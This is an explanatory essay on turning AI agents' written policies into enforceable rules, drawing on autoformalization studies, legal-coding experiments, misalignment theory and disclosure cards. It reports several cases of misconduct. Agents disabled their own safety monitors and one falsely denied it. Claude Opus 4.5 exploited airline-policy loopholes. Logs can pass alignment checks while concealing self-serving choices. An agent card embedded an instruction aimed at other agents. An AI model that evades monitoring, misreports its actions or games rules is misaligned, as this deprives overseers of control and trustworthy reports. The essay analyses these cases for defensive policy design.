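Habib and colleagues compared the rules with the sentences themselves. They marked the outputs with help from a language model, without knowing which system had produced each one. Requiring an exact match with an annotator's rules is too strict, because it counts `appointment_detail` and `appointment_details` as different. A "faithful" rating allows minor problems, such as a name that is slightly too general, while 77.0 percent of sentences had no problem at all. That may be the safer figure for access control, since a slightly general name can still give someone access to more than the sentence allows.

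In 18 of the 31 sentences with errors, the system recorded a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing belongs to another. For instance, a sentence saying that a doctor "is presented with" a list of appointments means the doctor may view it, but the system might record only that the list is part of the software. Another seven errors were duties with the wrong trigger, and four were dropped conditions.

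A faithful rule can still lose part of its meaning when it is loaded into a policy engine. Habib and colleagues used the Policy Machine, an engine from the US standards institute NIST. It can't evaluate conditions, so 98 of the 715 permissions applied at all times instead of only when their condition held. The researchers recommend leaving those permissions out, so that the engine refuses the requests and another program can check the conditions. The engine also received both "must" and "may" as permissions, so a sentence that says a clerk must send a notice would only let the clerk send one.

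### The medical policy in Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) tests whether a pipeline of this kind can automatically translate more of Hong and colleagues' 88-rule medical policy than the 23 rules that team had coded by hand. Gemini 3 Pro drafted rules in the policy language Cedar. Cedar's own tools then checked them for errors and conflicts, and another model compared them with the policy's text.

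They conclude that it does but don't report how many of the 88 rules the translation covers. Their published rule files divide the policy into 56 numbered points and contain rules for 17 of them. Some points contain several rules, so 17 of 56 can't be compared directly with 23 of 88. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they deal with things like how the assistant presents itself and explains its reasoning. To make the comparison fairer, Mondl and colleagues also copied in some checks that are in Hong and colleagues' code but not in the policy's text.

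The researchers tested the rules by replaying recorded runs and counting how many Cedar would have blocked. It would have blocked almost every run in which the agent tried to write to a medical record.

| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs that tried to write | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | General web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Ordinary | A separate tool for each job | 84 | 79 (94%) |
| Ordinary | The same, with the hand-coded rules | 86 | 85 (99%) |
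| Adversarial | General web requests | 34 | 34 (100%) |
| Adversarial | A separate tool for each job | 33 | 33 (100%) |
| Adversarial | The same, with the hand-coded rules | 32 | 32 (100%) |

In the adversarial tasks, a simulated user tries to get the agent to break a rule, so blocking those writes is good. The ordinary tasks are not designed to provoke violations, and they include work a hospital would want done, such as ordering medication. A rule set that blocks nearly all writes in the ordinary tasks may be very good at catching careless agents, or it may be useless in a hospital.

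The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, reasonably require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it changes a record. Software checks for this by looking for the patient's details in the agent's message and a confirming word in the user's reply. A block was right if the agent hadn't asked for confirmation, but wrong if the user had agreed in words the software didn't recognise.

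Other rules look too strict regardless of what the agents did. One of the copied checks rejects any order with a stated priority other than "stat", which means immediately, and it fired 280 times. Another rule rejects "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. Together, they block every routine order that states a priority. The rules don't strictly contradict each other, because an order with no stated priority gets through, so the conflict is easy to miss.

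Translation also added a numerical limit. The written policy requires the assistant to retrieve only the information it needs, while the Cedar rule forbids requests for more than 50 records. Mondl and colleagues chose 50 because legitimate requests in the recorded runs were usually for ten or fewer. The requirement counts as covered, even though the rule would stop a doctor from reviewing 60 blood tests from a long illness and an assistant could still fetch 40 records unrelated to the question.

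Replaying old runs can't show whether the rules are too strict, because a recorded agent can't respond when Cedar refuses a write. A live agent might read the reason, ask the user and try again, as Hong and colleagues' agents seem to have done. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage and did not test whether an agent could still do its job, though they warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way. A single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 100 percent in every row of the table. To tell good enforcement from excessive restriction, someone would have to label the attempted writes as proper or improper, or run live agents under the rules and count the tasks they complete.

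The number of blocked runs isn't a reliable measure of coverage either. Mondl and colleagues write that Cedar consistently blocked a larger share of runs than had broken the hand-coded rules, which they take as a sign of broader coverage. But by their own figures for agents with general web tools on ordinary tasks, Cedar blocked 30.3 percent of runs, while 39.0 percent had broken the hand-coded rules. The gap seems to come from runs that only read records, because Cedar blocked all 89 runs that tried to write but only 2 of the other 211. This is probably because several of the Cedar rules on reading apply only to specific tools, which those agents didn't have.

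### Why 74 percent and 22 percent don't conflict

For example, the instruction to run the full test suite before committing is enforceable by Hong and colleagues' standard, since a programmer could look up the test command and block commits until it has run. By Zheng and colleagues' standard, the instruction is observable but not self-contained because it doesn't give the command, so it would count towards the 74 percent but not the 22 percent.

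Hong and colleagues' 74 percent is most comparable to the 83 percent of policies that a system could observe in the other study. Both figures assume that someone will supply the missing facts. Without those facts, the figure is 22 percent, so most of the gap between 22 and 83 percent comes from missing local knowledge, which an operator can supply.

The 74 percent figure probably doesn't carry over to an ordinary company's policy. Hong and colleagues could only use policies with checkable rules, which few benchmarks have, and they asked for "verifiable" rules when they had a model draft the medical policy. But they describe their figure as a lower bound, because methods they didn't consider might enforce more. None of these studies weights requirements by importance, so a rule about a car's fog lights counts as much as one that prevents treatment of the wrong patient.

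All the figures also depend on which requirements someone chose to write down. The hazard analysis for the medical policy produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and Hong and colleagues worked from a small random sample to keep the task manageable. A different sample might have raised or lowered the 60 percent figure for that policy, even though the assistant and its risks would have been the same.

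An operator can raise coverage by deleting text. Suppose the household's written policy has ten requirements and six of them have become rules, so coverage is 60 percent. If the operator deletes the other four, such as "don't be pushy with sellers", because they are too vague, coverage rises to 100 percent. The policy engine still applies the same six rules, but the assistant has lost four instructions it might have followed. Her unwritten preference for the shop down the road doesn't affect either percentage.

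## Where correct rule-following departs from what was wanted

An agent can obey every rule in the file and still do something the operator would object to. A rule may allow readings its author never noticed, or it may leave out something the operator cares about. A speed limit seems unlikely to cause either problem, since checking it only requires comparing two numbers.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

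*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti, 2013) describes an experiment on turning a simple law into code. The experiment used speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a list of the speed limits along the route. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, 52 programmers, working independently, each wrote a program to count the violations in an hour-long commute and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that they were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks.

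One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The researchers also explained the specification to this group in person.

The programs issued anywhere from no speeding tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes this range to whether a programmer coded the letter or the intent of the law. Giving programmers a specification narrowed the differences but didn't remove them.

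A ten-second example shows how programs can disagree this much. Suppose the limit is 50 mph and a car's speed each second is 49, 51, 52, 51, 50, 49, 51, 58, 57 and 49.

| What earns a ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 6 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 50 | 2 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 55 | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 60 | 0 |

All four programs compare the numbers correctly. They differ on questions that rarely come up for an officer with a speed gun, who usually takes one reading of each car.

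A specification can settle how to count violations more easily than how strict to be. Most officers ignore the first 5 to 10 mph over the limit. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly to it. A program with no tolerance would fine that driver, and a specification could make all 52 programs do so.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators write laws assuming, without saying so, that enforcement will be lenient and leave room for discretion. If so, a machine that punishes every violation enforces a stricter law than legislators wanted. The paper recommends keeping human judgement in one part of the process whenever another part is automated, which gives up some of the savings from automation.

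Some automated systems depart from the written rule on purpose. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the system that calls balls and strikes automatically, also finds a deliberate gap between a clear rule and how technology enforces it. The household's operator might want some tolerance too. If a lamp costs $100.40, her shopping assistant has to stop and ask, although she may have set the limit at $100 only because it was a round number.

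Putting a lawyer on the programming team may not be enough. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), fifteen teams turned part of the US bankruptcy code into software that advises ordinary people. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice the errors. The specification in the speeding experiment may have worked better because experts had settled its content before anyone wrote code, whereas the bankruptcy teams had to interpret the law while coding. Bankruptcy law is also much more complicated than a speed limit.

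### Terms that nobody writes down

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party owes in every possible situation, and nobody can write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for 200 dollars leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with the objectives designers give AI systems. People leave things out of both because they can't foresee every case, because working out and writing down more terms takes too much work, or because nobody could check whether a term had been met. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it later, when they know more, as the writers of an agent's policy do when they include an escalation rule.

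In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover paid on the same terms would walk around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and shared norms add these consequences to her contract, although neither party wrote them down.

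A policy engine enforces only the rules it is given. If the rules permit an agent to carry boxes along a path where a vase stands, the engine allows the step that breaks the vase. The agent's language model has probably learned many of the relevant norms from its training text and may avoid the vase without being told to, but the policy file doesn't guarantee that.

A rule to disturb as little as possible would stop a robot carrying boxes from breaking a vase in its path, but the rule would be wrong in other cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients and there is no time to go around the vase. Most people would then want the robot to break it, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers shouldn't try to build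 one community's norms into a machine. They want machines that can consult the norms of the place they are in, which nobody knew how to build in 2018.

Adding terms can also make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about work that is only partly measurable. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. An operator who scores a customer-service agent on how quickly it closes cases could have the same problem, because the score doesn't measure whether the agent solved them.

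### An objective that omits something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much damage can result from leaving things a person values out of an agent's objective. In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and her utility *U* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a gain in one attribute eventually requires a loss in another. The agent maximizes a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes. Each attribute *i* has a minimum, *b*ᵢ, below which it can't fall.

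According to Theorem 1 of "Consequences of Misaligned AI", if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further to improve one that the objective includes.

This isn't necessarily bad, because the minimum may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which utility can be driven arbitrarily low. For every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact, which here means that it is closed and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. Under this condition, for any incomplete objective and any *u*, the agent eventually drives utility down to *u* or lower, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough,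 but this isn't guaranteed if the condition fails.

The main step of the proof considers the set of possible states with utility of at least *u*. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the agent could still score higher by giving up some of an omitted attribute. Any higher-scoring state must be outside the set, so an agent that keeps improving its score has to reach a state with utility below *u*.

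Suppose the two attributes are savings and privacy, and sellers give the household's assistant discounts in return for personal details. Disclosing *d* details earns total discounts of 20√*d* dollars, so each new detail earns less than the one before. The household would pay 2 dollars to keep each detail private, so its real gain is 20√*d* − 2*d* dollars. The assistant's objective includes only savings.

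| Details disclosed | Savings (the objective) | Loss of privacy | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 800 | −400 |
| 900 | 600 | 1,800 | −1,200 |

The household does best at 25 details, but the assistant continues past that point because the savings keep rising. With enough details, the household's loss would exceed any given amount.

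Small changes to the example make the omission harmless. If every detail always earned 3 dollars, the household would gain 1 dollar on each one and would never want the assistant to stop. Theorem 2 wouldn't apply, because the household could do well however far the assistant went. If the household had only 25 details to disclose, the assistant would disclose them all and stop at the best point. Even with 64 details, the household would come out 32 dollars ahead.

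Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts by advertising revenue and quality of engagement, but not by diversity or community well-being. Overall utility rises at first and then falls. An operator who tested this objective only briefly would see utility improve and might reasonably conclude that the objective works.

An objective can also fail even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can collect a large reward, *M*, by reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer also gives a reward of *M*/20 for staying at an intermediate step, the agent earns more on average by staying there, so it never pursues the goal. A shopping assistant given a small bonus for each price comparison might similarly keep comparing prices and never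 buy the product.

### Agents with constraints but no objective

None of this shows that a policy file with gaps leads to disaster, because a constraint gives the agent nothing to maximise. If the household's assistant buys a kettle when asked, stays within the spending limit and then stops, it isn't pushing anything to an extreme, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

But an operator usually gives an agent a task as well as rules. If she tells the assistant to find the lowest price it can, its objective includes only one attribute. Rules can then limit the damage. A rule against disclosing more than 25 details would stop the assistant at the best point in the example, and a limit of 64 would still leave the household better off. In the theorem's terms, such a rule raises the minimum for privacy.

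The limit of 25 personal details protects only the user's privacy, however. If sellers also give discounts to customers who accept slow delivery or a stream of marketing emails, an assistant that has reached the limit could start trading away her time instead. To prevent that, she would have to anticipate the problem and write another rule. The same applies to a list of weighted values, which is an objective even if it is labelled something else on the card. A card that weighs price against personal details but omits delivery gives the assistant a reason to choose the slowest shop.

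The theorem does not establish how hard a real agent will optimize. A language model asked for the best price might compare five shops and pick one, and the theorem does not estimate the harm from that.

Following rules correctly can defeat their purpose even when the rules contain no numerical objective. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines the European regulation on truck drivers' hours, which is meant to prevent accidents by ensuring that drivers rest. The paper describes a pattern of driving that the regulation permits for nine hours straight, even though it would almost certainly exhaust the driver. It suggests that the legislators never considered this pattern. A company's route-planning software could find it by searching for the most productive legal timetable, even if nobody meant to evade the law.

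### A ticket that can't be changed

A more recent case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a language model released in November 2025. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the model played an airline employee and tried to help simulated customers. Its written policy didn't allow changes to flights booked in basic economy, the cheapest fare.

The model was supposed to refuse flight changes on basic economy bookings. Instead, it often found a way to get customers what they wanted without breaking the policy's wording. In one approach, it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired date, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. In the other, it used a rule allowing cabin upgrades to move the customer out of basic economy, then changed the flight, which was now allowed. In some cases it moved the customer back down afterwards. Its written reasoning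 suggested sympathy for customers in difficulty, such as one who needed to reschedule after a death in the family.

These solutions lowered the model's score, which rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent when Anthropic corrected the airline tasks. The corrections also fixed other errors in the tasks, so the loopholes account for only part of the increase. An older model, Claude Opus 4.1, improved nearly as much, from 63 to 77.9 percent.

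On one reading, the model exploited a loophole. The airline sells basic-economy tickets for less on the condition that passengers can't change them. Suppose a basic-economy ticket costs 150 dollars and an economy ticket costs 220. If a passenger upgrades for 70 dollars, changes his flight, then downgrades and gets the 70 dollars refunded, he has had a changeable ticket for 150. If every agent did this, nobody would need to pay more for a ticket they can change.

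On the other reading, the model gave good service. If the customer stays in economy, he has paid 220 dollars, the same as everyone else who can change a flight. The airline chose to offer upgrades and to let economy passengers make changes. A human employee might well suggest the same thing, and the airline would earn another 70 dollars.

The better reading depends on why the airline forbids the change. If it wants people to pay for flexibility, a permanent upgrade serves that purpose but a temporary one defeats it. If it wants to know early how many seats are taken on each flight, both upgrades defeat the purpose. Cancelling and rebooking raises the same question. An airline that keeps the original fare has sold two tickets, while one that refunds it has given the customer a free change. The test's designers expected a flat refusal because they thought such an airline would want one.

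The following rules would close more of the gap, but they also affect other customers.

| Rule | Upgrade, then change | Cancel, then rebook | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes while the booking is in basic economy | Allowed | Allowed | Nobody |
| No changes if the original booking was in basic economy | Refused | Allowed | People who upgraded for good |
| The same, and no new booking on that route for 30 days after cancelling a basic-economy ticket | Refused | Refused | People who cancelled and later need to fly after all |
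| No changes to a basic-economy flight by any route | Refused | Refused | Depends on how the judge interprets "by any route" |

Software with access to the booking history can check the first three rules, but the last requires judgement. Anthropic reports that the loopholes disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a change, not just direct changes. It advises businesses to write precise policies, especially when they want to prevent an outcome rather than just one way of reaching it. This worked because the model read the policy. A policy engine given the same sentence would have to send each case to a model to judge.

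### An instruction taken as permission

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had disabled or weakened the software that monitors them for misbehaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes both. One agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the false denial.

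OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents in these cases followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. A false denial is hard to explain as eagerness, but eagerness could explain why the alerts were switched off. If they went out through the chat app, switching them off was one way to follow the instruction to send no messages.

To prevent this, the policy would have had to identify the monitor's settings as a protected resource and deny changes to them, whatever the task. A rule forbidding an action called "disable_alerts" would probably not have helped, because coding agents can switch alerts off by editing files, and this agent had good reason to edit files in the system it was repairing. The policy could also have stated that automatic alerts don't count as the agent's messages.

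That would not have covered the agent that copied code, because an agent can leave the monitor out of a new copy without changing any protected file. A rule for this case would have to apply to the result, for example "allow a program to start only if its monitor is running". A gate can check that before each launch, provided the agent can't edit the gate. The same rule would cover several other cases OpenAI had seen in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

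A policy engine has an advantage here because it never treats a rule about one thing as permission for another. "Send no messages" is a prohibition, so it could not have authorised a change to the alerts, but a separate rule letting the agent edit everything in the testing system would have. No rule about tool calls would have stopped the false denial, which was just a message to the programmer.

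These rules also make monitors harder to maintain, because an agent that can't change their settings has to ask a person whenever a repair involves them. Before October, an operator might have thought the rules weren't worth the trouble.

### What the repairs cost

Refusing by default blocks actions the operator forgot to list. It doesn't help in the airline case, because the policy permitted both the upgrade and the later change. It also blocks ordinary work. The household's assistant, for example, couldn't buy anything because its card omits "purchase".

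Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a similar default for effects, under which the agent must leave every unmentioned attribute as it is. Any improvement in the objective is then a real improvement. But the agent has to know what the unmentioned attributes are, or else change almost nothing. It must also forgo every worthwhile trade. In the discount example, the assistant could not disclose any details, so the household would miss out on the 50 dollars.

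Operators can also write down what a rule is for. The airline might add that it forbids changes so that people who want flexibility buy a more expensive ticket. An agent could then accept a permanent upgrade and refuse a temporary one, which none of the rules in the table achieves. However, somebody has to judge whether each case serves the purpose, and words like "flexibility" have the same open texture as "vehicle". An agent might also use the purpose as an excuse, arguing that a grieving customer never wanted flexibility, so the ban doesn't apply to him. The airline could prevent this by letting the purpose add refusals but not remove them, but then the purpose couldn't help a customer whom the wording excludes by accident. Stating a purpose also makes the rules less predictable. A truck driver can check a timetable against a limit on hours, but can't be sure in advance whether an inspector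 will judge it too tiring.

A more general fix is to add one rule that forbids the agent from defeating the purpose of any other rule. This saves the operator from predicting each loophole. But many actions, such as the assistant's two 90-dollar orders, look the same whether or not the agent is avoiding a rule. The judge has to either guess the agent's reason or block such actions every time. The added rule also protects only the purposes behind written rules. The operator never wrote a rule about her preference for the shop down the road, so an assistant that never buys there doesn't violate the added rule.

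The remaining option is to expect gaps and revise the policy as they appear. OpenAI reports that it built tests from failures it had observed, and that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which revision is guaranteed to help in their model. The objective must name the attributes that currently matter most, taking into account the resources each takes to improve. The agent must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly relative to how often the person conducts a review. If the agent might waste resources, the best outcome the person can guarantee is no gain, by switching the agent off at once.

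In the discount example, each of the first 25 details saves at least 2 dollars, and each later one saves less. If the household reviews the assistant after every five details, it can stop the disclosures at 25 and keep the 50 dollars. If the assistant discloses 400 details before the first review, the household has lost 400 dollars and can't make those details private again. Revision also depends on an accurate account of what happened, and the agent in OpenAI's second case did not give the programmer one.

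Operators can also find gaps before they cause real harm by testing the agent with simulated customers. Anthropic found both airline loopholes this way, before any passenger had used them. But the agent could still find a third after a revision that closes only those two, so the operator has to repeat the test after each change to the policy or the model.

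## What published cards show about behaviour

An operator can test her own agent, but a shop or regulator that deals with the agent often has only its published card. Suppose a furniture shop sees on the household's card that the shopping assistant must ask a person before spending more than 100 dollars. How much the shop can infer from this about the assistant's behaviour depends on what the operator does with the card.

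If every payment passes through a policy engine that enforces the card, an order for 140 dollars can't go through without a person's approval. If the agent reads the card as part of its instructions, the shop learns what the operator told the agent to do, which the agent will probably follow. If the card only informs outsiders, the shop learns what the operator claims. The file can be identical in all three cases, so the shop can't tell which one applies by reading it.

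### Privacy policies that browsers could read

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C published in 2002, was a large-scale attempt to use machine-readable declarations on the web. Websites used it to describe what they did with visitors' data, and browsers could compare the description with each visitor's preferences. It was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies, which would take an estimated 244 hours a year according to *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013), a paper by one of P3P's designers.

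A site could publish a full policy and also send a compact policy, a short string of codes, with each cookie (a small file that a site stores in the visitor's browser). For example, `PHY` meant the site collected details such as a name, address or phone number, and `TEL` meant it used data for telemarketing. Adding an "o", as in `TELo`, meant visitors could opt out.

Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to filter third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the site the person is visiting, such as advertisers. By default, it blocked third-party cookies that had no compact policy, or whose codes showed that the company used identifiable data without giving people a choice.

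Companies therefore had a reason to publish codes, but not necessarily accurate ones. Browsers could block an honest company's cookies, and the format sometimes made its practices look worse than they were. Cranor gives the example of a site that shares anonymous preferences but not contact details. A compact policy couldn't distinguish between the two, so it would indicate that the site shared both.

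The filter was also easy to get past. Internet Explorer looked only for unacceptable combinations of codes. It didn't check whether the codes existed or whether any required ones were missing, so a made-up word passed.

For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to check them for invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions. They found errors in 11,176, or 34 percent. Six domains that hosted many sites accounted for nearly 40 percent of the faulty policies, and counting by domain lowers the error rate to 24 percent. Internet Explorer's default filter would have accepted about 98 percent of the faulty policies, including the first three in this table.

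| Compact policy | Where it appeared | What it told the browser | Error found by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AMZN` | Amazon | Nothing, because the code is made up | Yes |
| `DSP LAW` | Facebook | How the site handles privacy disputes | Yes |
| `CAO PSA OUR` | 2,756 sites | A little about access, research and sharing, but not which data the site collects | Yes |
| A string of 11 codes from a technical blog | 4,360 sites | Among other things, that the site keeps no identified information | No |

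The third policy came from Microsoft's support website, which recommended it as a way around a problem with cookies. The blog's policy contained no detectable errors. Leon and colleagues compared it with the ordinary privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They found no such policy on half the sites. Ten sites had one that mentioned cookies, and all ten were inconsistent with the codes. The 34 percent is therefore a lower bound on the share of inaccurate policies.

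The filter would have accepted 99 percent of the compact policies in the study, so a visitor could learn almost nothing about a site's privacy practices from knowing that its policy had passed.

Sites with a privacy seal didn't do much better. TRUSTe, which awarded such seals, had certified 391 of the sites with compact policies, and 34 percent of these 391 policies contained errors. TRUSTe later acknowledged that its routine reviews didn't cover P3P.

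### Why P3P failed

*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) states that P3P has no technical mechanism to make sites follow their policies, but that laws and self-regulatory programmes could provide enforcement. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by June 2012 no regulator had publicly taken action over one. A court dismissed a lawsuit over Amazon's P3P codes in December 2011, largely because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged any harm, although a judge later let one revised claim proceed.

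Industry had mostly lost interest by the time P3P came out, because pressure from the US government had eased. The working group closed in 2006 for lack of industry participation, without finalising version 1.1. Chrome, Safari and Firefox never adopted P3P. Microsoft's *MSIEPrivacySettings element* notes that Microsoft removed the P3P cookie settings from Windows 10. W3C retired the specification on 30 August 2018. Cranor had already concluded that P3P was "a useless standard" because nobody outside the companies enforced its accuracy.

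Critics complained that P3P's vocabulary was both too complicated and not expressive enough. Its designers considered about three dozen ways to describe who receives a visitor's data and settled on six. Cranor later found no use for showing people more than three. She thinks a lack of incentives was probably a larger barrier than the vocabulary, so a more expressive schema might not have saved P3P.

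People used privacy information when they could see it. In one experiment, 89 people used their own credit cards to buy two products from online shops. Most chose the cheapest shop when no privacy ratings were shown, but with ratings, a significant number paid more to buy from a shop with a better privacy policy. This makes honest labels valuable, but it also gives shops with poor privacy practices a reason to misstate them.

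### What developers leave blank

Even an honest card is of little use if the important parts are missing. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in October 2022. They used keyword searches to determine which sections each card's author had filled in.

| Section | Share of cards with it filled in |
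|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% |
| Limitations | 17.4% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% |

The cards of the 100 most popular models were more complete, with 47 percent covering evaluation and 39 percent covering limitations. About 85 percent of the environmental sections matched text that model-building tools insert automatically, so developers mostly didn't write them. Automatic insertion seems to be an easy way to get a field filled in, but it works only for facts that software can record.

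More recently, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined Hugging Face's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75 percent had safety-specific fields, but only 21 percent had a policy on acceptable use. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones because the study covered only popular models and checked different fields. Many of the safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the model had been tested. Downloads had almost no relation to how much a card disclosed, so popularity doesn't seem to lead developers to write better cards.

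Some of the information missing from model cards may be in other documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) followed the links in 26 model cards to other documents. The field for carbon emissions was blank in every card, but the technical papers contained more environmental information. An audit of cards alone can therefore underestimate what developers disclose, but a shop's software that reads only the card will still miss that information.

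Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They used websites, papers, product documentation and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

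Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, a model that gives bad financial advice in a chat poses a different risk once it can make payments.

Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers disclosed and did not test the agents, so a blank entry doesn't show that an agent is unsafe or that nobody has tested it. A filled-in entry may not be very informative either. HubSpot, a business software company, reports that a security firm tested its Breeze agents, but doesn't say how the firm tested them or what it found.

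### How a log passes the check

Mnemom's Agent Alignment Protocol is meant to provide evidence about behaviour by comparing an agent's logged decisions with its Alignment Card. The documentation for release 0.4.0 on PyPI describes the process.

A programmer first marks the functions that the software should log. When the agent uses one of them, the software writes an entry with the action, the alternatives the agent considered, its reason for choosing one, the values it applied and whether it had to ask a person. The checker then makes five comparisons:

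| Check | What the checker compares | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The action with the list of bounded actions | An action logged under a permitted name |
| Forbidden actions | The action with the list of forbidden actions | A forbidden action logged under another name |
| Escalation | The escalations the card requires with those in the log | A purchase logged at too low a price |
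| Values | The values the agent applied with the declared ones | A bad decision that cites a declared value |
| Behavioural similarity | The overall meaning of the entry with that of the card | A false explanation that sounds like the card |

The last check produces the similarity score, and a score below 0.50 triggers a warning. In the documentation's example, an entry passes with a score of 0.82. This means that the entry and the card are fairly similar in meaning, not that 82 percent of the agent's decisions complied with the card. Another function compares a series of recent entries with the card and raises an alert if the agent's behaviour seems to be drifting away from it.

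Even the simpler comparisons depend on how someone labels the actions. In Mnemom's sample entry, the action has the type "recommend" and the name "product_recommendation". The sample card permits "recommend", and the documentation describes matching actions by name. Read literally, the documentation would make Mnemom's own example a violation, though the checker may also check the type.

Suppose the household's assistant recommends an overpriced kettle because the seller pays a commission, and logs "best match for the user's needs" as its reason. The assistant took a permitted action and cited principal benefit, so the entry could pass every check. Mnemom acknowledges that an agent can produce perfect logs while acting against the interests of the person it serves.

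The card itself may also be bad. An agent that sends customers' addresses to advertisers passes if its card permits this. The log is only a sample, and it would miss every purchase if the programmer forgot to mark the function that makes them.

Mnemom adds that it has tested the protocol only on agents built on transformers, the design behind today's language models. The checks and stated limits are the same in releases 0.1.8 and 0.4.0.

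### What a signature proves

Agents also read one another's cards. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025, a company publishes a card at a standard web address to advertise what its agent can do. Another agent can read the card and decide whether to give the company's agent a task, without a person reviewing the choice.

The company may sign the card cryptographically with a secret key, and readers check the signature with the matching public key. If someone else alters the card, the signature no longer matches. But the company can also sign false statements. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a valid signature is evidence of a card's origin and integrity, but not of the truth of its claims.

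A probe of 36.1 million internet domains found 310 valid A2A cards. Two people reviewed each card's text and, after settling their disagreements, labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. One card claimed "94.7% accuracy" and told agents that its product "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. An agent that treats such text as an instruction may choose the product without comparing it with others.

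GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, along with 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also nearly half of the benign cards, so an agent that relied on it would reject many legitimate services.

These results concern only the text of the cards, since Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not check how the agents behaved. A translation agent's card might claim that the agent deletes every document after an hour. If the agent keeps documents for a year, neither a valid signature nor a careful reading of the card would reveal it. The signature would still help a customer show afterwards who had made the claim.

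### What would make a card informative

Outsiders would learn more from a card that identified which entries a policy engine enforces. The household's card could mark the spending limit as enforced and "no hidden fees" as something the agent has to judge. If the operator generated the public card from the file the engine uses, the two would also be less likely to diverge.

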